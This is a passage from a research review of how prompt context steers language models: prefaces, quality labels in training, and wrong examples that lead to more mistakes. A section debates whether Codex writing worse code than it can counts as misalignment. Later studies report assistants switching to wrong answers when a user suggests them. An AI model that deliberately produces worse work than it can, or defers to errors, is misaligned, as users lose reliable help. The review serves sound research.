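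Human judges marked each answer as true or false, and as informative or not. A refusal to comment counts as true but uninformative. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, in per cent:

| Preface | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary questions (default) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| The same six, with Professor Smith | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
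| No preface | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |

The Professor Smith preface nearly tripled the share of true answers, a bigger rise than the one Andreas reported, which started from 38%. Nearly all of the rise, however, came from true but uninformative answers, which went from about 2% of the total to about 37%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three points, and it was slightly higher with no preface. A person who took part of the test scored 87% on that measure.

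This experiment shows the harm from a bad source more clearly than the benefit from a good one. The professor preface cut the share of answers that were informative but false from 79% to 42%, which would help a user who might act on a myth. But the preface also told GPT-3 to decline when unsure, and the improvement may come from that instruction, with the professor's expertise contributing little. The conspiracy theorist's three answers contained no instructions, and they cut the share of true and informative answers by two fifths.

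The comparison was biased against the default preface, because the researchers had removed some questions that GPT-3 reliably got right with it. But the pattern was the same on the 380 questions they wrote without this filter. The average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 with the default preface to 0.60 with the professor and fell to 0.16 with the conspiracy theorist.

Lin, Hilton and Evans also used a program to reword the questions, and truthfulness hardly changed. For example, GPT-3 answered that goldfish have a three-second memory with either wording of the question. The preface therefore mattered far more than the wording of the question, at least when both wordings were grammatical.

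### Making a base model act as an assistant

The text before a question can introduce the answerer as an assistant instead of a professor. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used fourteen example conversations as a prompt to encourage helpful, honest and harmless answers. They then trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it, a method called context distillation.

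The results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version fit the text-prediction explanation well. In the GPT-3 family, larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model made a bland statement about mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Anthropic's model also became less truthful with size when it had no prompt. With the prompt built in, truthfulness rose slowly with size among the largest versions. A larger model is better at predicting what usually follows the text it is given. That may be a superstition when the text is only a question, but a careful reply when the text already includes fourteen of them.

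A much shorter prompt can be enough. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write that base models given a plain request tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer clumsily. Their remedy, URIAL, is a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, then gives three sample requests with polished replies. One reply declines to help torture a friend who stole money, another lists lawful ways to question a suspect, and the third lists sources of renewable energy.

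"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" tested a prompt called URIAL on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT scored the replies to 200 harmful requests for safety. Llama-2-7b, a base model from Meta, averaged 2.90 when the prompt only marked where the answer should go, and 4.33 with URIAL. Meta's own post-trained version scored 4.47. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their post-trained versions did, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7b and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70b.

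Style accounts for a good part of this. When URIAL replaced plain examples, the average length of Llama-2-7b's replies rose from 87 to 200 words. Their engagement score rose from 3.23 to 4.65, but their factuality score rose only from 3.56 to 4.16. The automatic judge may have given higher scores to longer and friendlier replies. People who compared pairs of replies agreed with the automatic judgments 87.8% of the time, so the ratings are a credible measure of what readers like, but readers may also prefer friendlier replies.

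The choice of examples mattered little. Mistral-7b scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples. Eight examples made Llama-2-7b safer but slightly worse in every other respect. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's idea, since three requests about theft, interrogation and energy can't have taught a model how to answer a thousand others.

Lin and colleagues also compared each token in the replies of post-trained models with what the base model would have chosen at that point. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They conclude that post-training mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

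But this comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because at each position its prompt was the assistant's own reply up to that point, which already provided most of the conditioning. A few different tokens at the start can also change the direction of a whole reply. The prompted base models remained weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need further training. Their post-trained models date from 2023, so the scores are of little use for judging how a base model with a good prompt would compare with today's assistants.

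### Where the practice fails

A good preface can make a model's answer look like careful work even when the answer is wrong. Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 the function $f(x) = x \cdot x$, asked for $f(f(3))$, and added a line suggesting that the problem be split into steps. GPT-3 wrote out steps and arrived at 27. The right answer is 81, since $f(3)$ is 9 and $f(9)$ is 81. The prompt had made a worked solution probable, but the model still had to do the arithmetic correctly.

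Another of their prompts told a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. The question was how humanity should make sure advanced AI is aligned, and GPT-3 chose Elon Musk. GPT-3 also wrote that the narrator was surprised, because they had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. A model that picks its own expert will tend to pick the name that usually appears in text about the topic.

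Long outputs also drift away from the quality of their opening, because the model's own mistakes become part of the prompt and serve as evidence about the author. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes GPT-3 giving a character a cell phone in a story set in Victorian times. The model then had to predict how a text would continue if its author had made that mistake. According to Janus, the pseudonymous researcher who collected such cases, characters often began to realise that they were in a story when the model made a mistake like this.

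Rare slips add up over a long text. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing one, the chance that 50 sentences contain none is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. A strong opening stays in the prompt, but its share of the prompt shrinks as the text grows.

A document can also end too soon. GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, would often write a few lines of a poem, produce the marker that ends a document, and start a news article. Branwen saw much less of this with GPT-3, though Sabeti's copyright notices show a similar problem. A copyright notice naturally follows a title and an author's name, so it was a reasonable prediction, but it was useless as a story.

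Users dealt with these failures mostly by hand. They generated a few sentences at a time, kept the best of several versions and corrected the text before the model continued. Branwen estimated that finding one good poem meant reading 50 to 100 from GPT-2, but only three to five from GPT-3 once the prompt was right. Many of the impressive samples from those years therefore depended partly on human selection and editing, as well as on the prompt.

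## What happens when training text is labelled by quality or source?

Researchers who train their own models can score each training document for quality or note its source, then put the result in front of the text as a label. They train the model to predict text as usual, and when they use it, they put the label for good text in front of the request. They therefore know which label went with good text in training, whereas people who wrote prefaces for GPT-3 had to guess which phrases did. For example, those people couldn't check whether "Here is an award winning short story:" usually came before a good story or an advertisement.

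In the sum over hidden authors, the label $c$ becomes a second piece of evidence, next to the prompt:

$$P(a \mid q, c) = \sum_k P(k \mid q, c)\, P(a \mid q, k)$$

Labels therefore directly test the text-prediction explanation. Suppose a base model answers the same maths problems after the label "low" and again after "high". Neither label adds anything about the problems, so the information explanation predicts no difference. Input damage is an unlikely cause of any difference because both labels are short and occur in the training data. The adaptation explanation requires post-training, which a base model hasn't had. If the answers after "high" are more often correct, the model must have learned what sort of text goes with each label.

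### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. Each passage began with a control code, a word such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews" that named its source. The model learned to predict each token from this code and the tokens before it.

The model wrote about a scream and a spider when given the code "Horror" and the words "A knife". Given "Reviews" and the same words, it wrote that a knife is a tool and that this one does the job well, then added a rating of 4.0. Some web pages in the training data began with their address, so a user could also start a prompt with an invented address to suggest a subject or a date.

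The model can also work in reverse, estimating which source most probably produced a given passage. This applies Bayes' rule in the same way as the example of careful and careless authors, with sources in place of authors. Keskar and colleagues illustrated the codes with sample texts, which show that a code can control the kind of text the model produces, but not whether it can make an answer more accurate.

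### Tagging bad text or throwing it away

The Codex paper suggested labelling code by quality, and Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. A program scored every sentence or line of code in the training data. In tagged training, a marker for "good" or "bad" came before each one, depending on its score.

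They compared tagging with ordinary training and with four other ways to use the scores. Filtering discards documents with low scores. Unlikelihood training makes the tokens of bad passages less probable. The other two methods, borrowed from reinforcement learning, give more weight to passages with better scores.

A classifier gave the model's text an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary training, and 0.0011 after tagged training when the model was given the "good" marker. The tagged model had trained on the same offensive sentences but rarely produced anything like them. It was also slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, so the tags hadn't much reduced its general ability. Tags worked best when they were used from the start of training. On personal information, the score for unwanted content fell to 0.0013 with tags throughout training,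 and to 0.0018 with tags only in the second half.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to labelling. Models trained on filtered text wrote the code with the fewest breaches of the style guide. On code and personal information, however, their predictions differed most from those of a much more capable model. Korbak and colleagues treat this difference as a loss of ability.

On HumanEval, however, which tests whether programs work, the tagged model did worse than the ordinary one. Only filtering closed the gap, when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. The "good" marker had accompanied tidy code in training, and it led the model to write tidy code. None of the three scores measured whether the text was right, so this experiment shows a large effect on style and content but none on correctness.

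### Can a label make answers more correct?

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled training text by source in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text of each web page. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

They then gave a model with 1.6 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It got 54.7% right with no address in the prompt, 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum associated with offensive posts, and 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. On three other tests, the model scored four to five points higher with the trivia site's address than with the forum's.

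The addresses affect correctness, but they differ in more than quality. Short questions and answers are common on a trivia site, so its address may have helped the model recognise a quiz, much as "French:" and "English:" helped GPT-3 recognise a translation. Another of their results fits this reading. Addresses invented to suit each test raised the average over ten tests by only half a point when the prompt already contained five solved examples, which make the task obvious.

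Labels that mention only quality avoid this problem. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision. They converted the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high". They continued training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on labelled maths or labelled code, then tested it on problems preceded by each label. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs. The test scores are percentages.

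| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

The maths results are the best evidence so far that a quality label can make a text predictor's answers more correct. On the GSM8K school problems, changing the label from "low" to "high" raised the score by 21 points, though the problems were the same and the label contained no help with solving them. Most of the gain came from avoiding "low", as scores hardly differed among the labels above it.

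The "high" label gave the worst results on both code tests. Only about 3.5% of the code documents were labelled "high", and Cui and colleagues think these were unusually formulaic. After "high", the model wrote longer programs and more often relied on outside libraries that the test environment lacked. Missing libraries caused 11.7% of its answers on MBPP to fail, compared with 4.1% after "medium-low". The model had learned to imitate the code the judge rated highly, which was not the code most likely to pass the tests.

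An earlier version of the MBPP test made the "high" label look much worse. A model trained on a broader mixture of text scored 49.6% with no label and 21.8% after "high", mainly because "high" led it to give its functions more descriptive names, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" where the test expected "find_Volume". The automatic checker marked any other name wrong. When the prompt supplied the expected name, the model scored 59.4% after "high" and 52.1% with no label.

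Even this gain probably had little to do with quality, because the model scored 61.5% after "low". Only certain maths and code documents in its training data had labels, so any label signalled text from those collections. That may be why all five labels helped with programming. On the school maths problems, by contrast, the same model scored 21.2% after "low", 30.9% with no label and 43.9% after "high".

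Cui and colleagues also compared labelling with filtering. Models trained on maths documents from the top three levels did better than models trained only on the top level. The latter eventually got worse as they repeated the same small set of documents. A model can still learn from mediocre text, and the label lets the user steer the model away from producing it after training.

### What labels change during training

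Labels can also affect how much a model learns, even if nobody uses them in a prompt later. Gao and colleagues trained a model on text labelled with web addresses, and it matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The test prompts contained no addresses for either model. Each condition had only one training run.

The saving didn't depend on what the addresses meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, the average score was the same. A model could still learn which strings go with reliable pages, or it could benefit simply because the strings sort the pages into groups. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

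*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) supports the first. As Gao and colleagues describe the experiment, models trained on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text retained more of the biographies when a special token came before each one. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise the useful source, and that site names could do the same for real web pages. Their data had only two sources, though, which makes the useful one easy to pick out.

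Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to trust a source based on its past accuracy. They gave famous people random aliases and trained an existing 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of these aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used for definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that never did.

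The model then trained on new definitions, some with each string, and no questions. When the researchers later asked about the new aliases, it was more accurate on those that had come with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning, so the difference must have come from how reliable each had been earlier in training. The difference was larger when that reliability was more consistent, but it was small overall and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a string absent from the earlier training. This suggests that the model learned to discount definitions with the unreliable string more than to favour those with the reliable one.

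Attempts to repeat the savings in training have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, couldn't reproduce the gain with Gao and colleagues' procedure. Their own version, which mixed pages with and without full addresses throughout training, matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after only 60 billion. The gain appeared with five solved examples in the test prompts, but not with none. Labels with a quality score of 3, 4 or 5 didn't help. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompts of the model trained with these labels raised its average score from 46.6% to 47.0%.

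Those scores may have been too coarse, since the dataset contained only pages that scored 3 or higher. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested scores about ten times finer, which sped up training about as much as addresses did. Training with both addresses and fine scores gave no better final results than training on ordinary text. All these differences are about a point or less on the final average, far smaller than the effect of "low" and "high" on school maths.

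### What carries over to ordinary prompts

Ordinary models are not trained with these labels, and adding one from these experiments to a prompt has little effect. When Gao and colleagues put their invented addresses before the questions they gave an ordinary model, its average score rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. Wikipedia's address did make an ordinary model's text less toxic, though the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses.

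Written praise may help more than a one-word label. Cui and colleagues tried 50 opening lines, such as "A masterclass in technical documentation", on a model trained without labels. It averaged 49.6% with the best line, compared with 46.8% when the only options were a one-word label or nothing. On competition maths the difference was nine points. But they chose the line by its scores on the same tests, which exaggerates the gain. The 50 lines also included criticism, such as "Poor quality content", so the comparison shows that some opening line helped, but not that praise did.

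Models trained without labels may be better than those trained with them at inferring quality from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with 32 possible sets of grammatical rules. Some models saw labels identifying the rules for half of their training texts, while others saw no labels. All the models then had to continue unlabelled text. Given the first five tokens, models trained without labels wrote a grammatical continuation 81% of the time, while models whose labels had fully identified the rules never did. Given 25 tokens, the two groups did about equally well.

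When a label states a text's quality or source, learning the subtler signs in the text improves a model's predictions less. Most models have had to rely on those signs, so a weak response to artificial labels doesn't mean that they ignore spelling or vocabulary.

But those signs are weaker evidence than a label. In the example with two kinds of author, a perfect label would set accuracy at 90% for careful authors or 50% for careless ones. Suppose instead that the only clue is a typing error that careless authors are 1.5 times as likely to make. The weight on careful authors then drops from 0.30 to 0.22, and accuracy drops from 62% to 59%. A real prompt contains many such clues, and they often conflict, as when an expert types in a hurry.

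The judge in Cui and colleagues' experiment scored whole documents, including any solutions in them, so a "high" label was direct evidence about the quality of a solution. A user's writing, by contrast, is evidence only about the question, and votes on Stack Overflow suggest that the quality of questions and the quality of their answers are only weakly correlated.

The effect of labels also shrank when Cui and colleagues went on to train their models on example replies, which were labelled too. The labelled models then led the ordinary ones by only one or two points on average, down from about six. They attribute this to the replies being more alike in quality, so that there was less difference for the labels to mark.

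## Do mistakes in the prompt lead to more mistakes?

A label such as "low" states the quality of a text, but a user who pastes a faulty program into a prompt often doesn't know about the fault. The text-prediction explanation implies that the fault will lead the model to make more like it, even in unrelated work, while the information explanation implies that it won't. Code is good for testing this because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of its style.

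### Buggy examples before an unrelated task

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on Codex, using 158 of the HumanEval programming problems. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. In one condition the three solutions were correct, and in another each had a bug. A further condition had no solved problems.

The buggy programs look normal. One function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but because of a single wrong letter in the code, it sorts the whole sentence for each word. Another should list the planets between two given ones. It works for Mercury and Uranus but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury. The function Codex had to write didn't depend on any of these programs, so Codex could have ignored them.

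Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. It also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones. Some prompts included a comment before the new problem with the instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little.

The result is hard to explain by a lack of information, because a human programmer who read the comment would have known what to do. If the comment had been missing, the user might conceivably have wanted faulty programs, perhaps as exercises for students. For a text predictor, however, the comment is one more line in the file, and a line that mentions earlier bugs may even be a sign that the file is buggy.

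The gap's growth with model size also fits text prediction, since a larger model should be better at detecting subtle bugs. But the gap could widen just because larger models solve more problems to begin with. With one attempt per problem on the full HumanEval test, the smallest Codex model solved 2% of the problems and the largest solved 28.8%. A model that solves 2% can't lose more than two percentage points. The share of its successes that each model loses would be a better measure of how sensitive it is to bugs.

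Another objection is that the bugs may only have made the prompt harder for Codex to process. Chen and colleagues replied that public code is full of such bugs. This is convincing for each bug taken alone, because one wrong letter hardly makes a program harder to process, but less so for the whole prompt. Three clear descriptions in a row, each followed by a program that doesn't do what the description says, may be rare even if each bug is common. A good control would be three correct but oddly written solutions. If those lowered the score just as much, the bugs themselves would not be the cause.

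### Should this count as misalignment?

Chen and colleagues called the result misalignment and proposed a test for it. Suppose a model produces B when the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it can produce A and can also tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. If it can't produce A, it is incompetent rather than misaligned.

A model counts as "capable" of something here if a different prompt, a little further training or a change to its internal numbers can bring the ability out. Codex passed the first part of the test because it wrote better code after correct examples. For the second part, the researchers assumed that a little training could teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code.

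The assumption is safe, but it makes the second condition very easy to meet. Nearly any language model could learn to spot a fixed sentence, so nearly any avoidable mistake after such a sentence would count as misalignment. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their definition had problems and did not present it as final.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, praised the experiment in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah expects that dangerous AI systems will likewise "know" how to do what people want but won't be "motivated" to do it. A reader objected that a model like Codex simulates whatever process produced the text. The reader argued that its training rewarded probable continuations rather than an understanding of what the user meant, so following buggy code with more buggy code is the intended behaviour.

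Shah answered that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem. People call an AI system misaligned when it exploits a badly specified reward, even though it too does exactly what its training rewarded. The reader then suggested that "misaligned" seemed wrong because the behaviour was obvious to anyone who knew how Codex worked. Shah replied that a system can be obviously bad and still be misaligned, and the reader eventually accepted the term.

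Shah and the reader both expected Codex to continue buggy code with buggy code, so they disagreed only about the word. Whether it fits depends on whose purpose Codex is judged by. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from an autocomplete tool wants code that works, and Codex failed at that. The reader made the more interesting point that a model with no motivation may be easier to control, because a new prompt is enough to change what it does. Shah thought, without much confidence, that a powerful model would need a motivation to help.

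### A bug in code that has to stay

A programmer's mistake is often in the function the model has to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They took working solutions to HumanEval problems, reversed one operator in each, such as by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and cut the program off some way after the change. This gave them 1,896 unfinished programs for models to complete. The table gives the percentage of completed programs that passed the tests, with one attempt each.

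| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with one bug | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

The models did worse when given the beginning of a program with a single bug than when given no beginning. The same happened with real mistakes from programming contests, where the researchers compared a user's rejected program with the version that the site later accepted. The models correctly completed 24% to 38% of the beginnings taken from accepted programs, but only 1% to 4% of those taken from rejected programs.

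These drops are huge, but they are weak evidence about text prediction. One of the problems asks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The original program adds each transaction to the balance, and the altered one subtracts it. The natural next line checks whether the balance is below zero, which works in the original program but not in the altered one. To make the altered program work without fixing the bug, the model would have to check whether the balance is *above* zero, which few programmers would think of writing. So a model can fail even when it continues the program as a good programmer normally would.

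Part of the drop also comes from the test's design, because Dinh and colleagues kept only those changes that made the original ending fail. In 90% of the failures they examined from the larger CodeGen model in the table, the model's usual completions stayed the same after the bug was added and no longer fitted the code. Most of these failures therefore came from the model not reacting to the bug, whereas on the text-prediction explanation it would fail because it reacted by writing worse code.

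A model that can only add text to the end can't remove the error, so Dinh and colleagues tried several ways of changing the code. When a second model rewrote the most suspicious line before the larger CodeGen model continued, the score rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. Repairing the finished program instead raised the score to 23.6%, but when the beginning had no bug, it lowered the score from 54.9% to 27.7%. On the contest programs, discarding the user's code worked best for this model, but the score was still only 8.6%. An assistant that can edit a whole file is in a better position than these models were, provided it notices the bug.

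Models can also reproduce a bug from their training data, even when the prompt shows no sign of carelessness. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5, completing code with a history of bugs, wrote the original faulty call again. Public code often contains both the faulty version of a program and the later correction, and a model may have learned the wrong one.

### What happens inside a model after false examples

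The Codex experiment showed that the model could write better code than it did, but not where in its processing the better answer was lost. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for that point in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models examples of short texts, such as positive and negative film reviews, with either correct or false labels. The false labels were consistent, so in a toy version of the task, every vegetable in the examples might be labelled "sport", and the model would then have to label "beet".

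Over 14 sets of real texts, GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that fitted the pattern of the false examples, and after 40 of them it did so twice as often as at the start. If the false labels had only confused it, it should have chosen among the wrong labels at random. The Codex experiment did not include this check for confusion.

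A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each revising the numbers it receives from the one before. Halawi and colleagues worked out what answer the model would give if it stopped after each layer. In the early layers, it was about equally accurate whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. In GPT-J, a gap in accuracy opened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every set of texts, and false examples lowered accuracy from then on. Skipping everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only about one and a half percentage points with correct ones.

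The researchers traced much of the damage to attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some heads in the late layers picked out earlier examples of the same class and made their labels more probable. Switching off five of these heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples. Switching off five random heads had hardly any effect. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only the toy task, so these heads seem to copy labels this way in general.

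This is good evidence that a model can work out a better answer than the one it gives, but weaker evidence that the model inferred that the author was careless. A person who saw 40 vegetables labelled "sport" might also label beet "sport", assuming the same rule applied. Random labels suggest no such rule, and they still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 28 for consistently false labels. However, random labels also give the model less information about the task, which may account for some of the 15-point drop.

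This kind of copying can't easily explain the Codex result. The examples there solved different problems and had different bugs, so Codex had no wrong answer to copy into the new function. It must have picked up something more general, such as a tendency for the programs in that file to be slightly wrong.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

In a long task, the model's own mistakes become part of its prompt, as the Victorian cell phone did in GPT-3's story. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the consequences with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn, the user sends one word and the model adds the word's value to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to the previous total, even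 if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make all later turns wrong.

The models in the first tests had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. Either long conversations are hard for the models, or mistakes lead to more mistakes.

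To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length matters. But among histories of the same length, accuracy was lower when more of the earlier answers were wrong.

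Larger models were more accurate over long histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

This experiment leaves fewer plausible explanations than the one on Codex. A wrong total should be no harder to process than a right one, and the user plainly wants correct sums, so damaged input and missing information probably explain little of the result. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model's training to find likely continuations, which also lets it learn from good examples. A history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely, much as evidence of a careless author makes mistakes more likely in the sum over hidden authors.

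The effect can be large even when mistakes are rare. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of turns until its first mistake and in 10% of turns after it. Over 100 turns it will make about 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. The chance of finishing with no mistakes is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, in both cases, so a test that counts only perfect runs would not show the difference.

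Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before they answer, gave a different result. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, which would mean it weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Or the models may have been less exposed to their earlier output, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. In that case, they may still have the tendency, but with less earlier output to trigger it.

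Another test gives the second reason some support. Ordinary models also did better, without any change to their training, when the researchers showed them only the last few turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but many tasks depend on something said much earlier. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Google's Gemma models at first, but the checks filled the space available for the conversation, and accuracy then collapsed sooner.

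Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. They read annotated failures on three tests and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to buy something kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough. An agent may repeat a mistake because the mistake is in its history, or because it can't come up with another approach.

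### Do newer assistants still follow mistakes?

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from mistakes in its prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems that came with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six of the models on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

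| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models' scores fell only slightly. On three other sets of competition problems, the effect of one wrong draft on GPT-5's score ranged from a six-point loss to a one-point gain. The open models lost much more, partly because the researchers had picked problems that the best of these models solved only some of the time. A wrong draft would have had less effect on very easy or impossible problems.

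Qwen3-32B is from the same family as the models that were unaffected by an entirely wrong history in the adding task. The results may differ because a wrong total from an earlier turn is of no use for looking up the next word, whereas a wrong solution to the same problem contains a method the model can reuse. Cheng and colleagues found signs of such reuse in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions they wrote without one.

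A mistake in the prompt can still hurt a model's answer after the model has been told about it, or has noticed it itself. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to a user's request for a repair. They labelled the draft as incorrect and warned the model not to copy its answer, but on most of the tests scores stayed well below those without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, but the Nemotron models largely recovered in such cases and sometimes did better than with no draft.

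Training can reduce the harm done by a wrong draft. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. On one competition, the model's score when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored with no draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial assistants, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on coding problems. For each assistant, they chose 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt, then asked again with a wrong solution in the conversation. Accuracy fell by an average of 45% when the wrong solution came as the user's suggestion, and by 36% when it appeared as the assistant's own answer in the five previous turns. These assistants are no longer the strongest, and the problems were hard for them.

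The adaptation explanation accounts for part of this, since post-training may have taught the assistants to agree with the user. But it doesn't easily explain why they also followed answers presented as their own. On controversial claims, the assistants switched from their usual side in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it came from the user.

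Much of what Nam and colleagues observed was copying. They planted random wrong answers in multiple-choice questions for seven smaller models. When the planted answer was repeated ten times, it made up between 75% and 99% of each model's mistakes. Correct solutions had a similar effect. Claude normally solved one simple programming problem by counting the letters that were out of place. After seeing a solution that listed every possible input with its answer, it repeated that solution exactly. A model can copy good and bad solutions alike without inferring anything about how competent their writers were.

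Mistakes about the problem at hand still make answers worse in assistants from 2025 and 2026, though the effect is small in the best reasoning models. This supports the text-prediction explanation less strongly than the Codex result did. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues tested the effect of putting faulty solutions to *other* problems before a new one. That test would show whether an assistant still treats bugs as a sign of the kind of work to produce.

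Research on agents also has mixed results. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes agents built on small models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. It relates this to an older finding that the more often a sentence appears in a model's input, the more likely the model is to write it again. But mistakes don't always lead to more mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error without help recovered from 56.8% of later ones. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% of those of other types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may also be easier to recover from.

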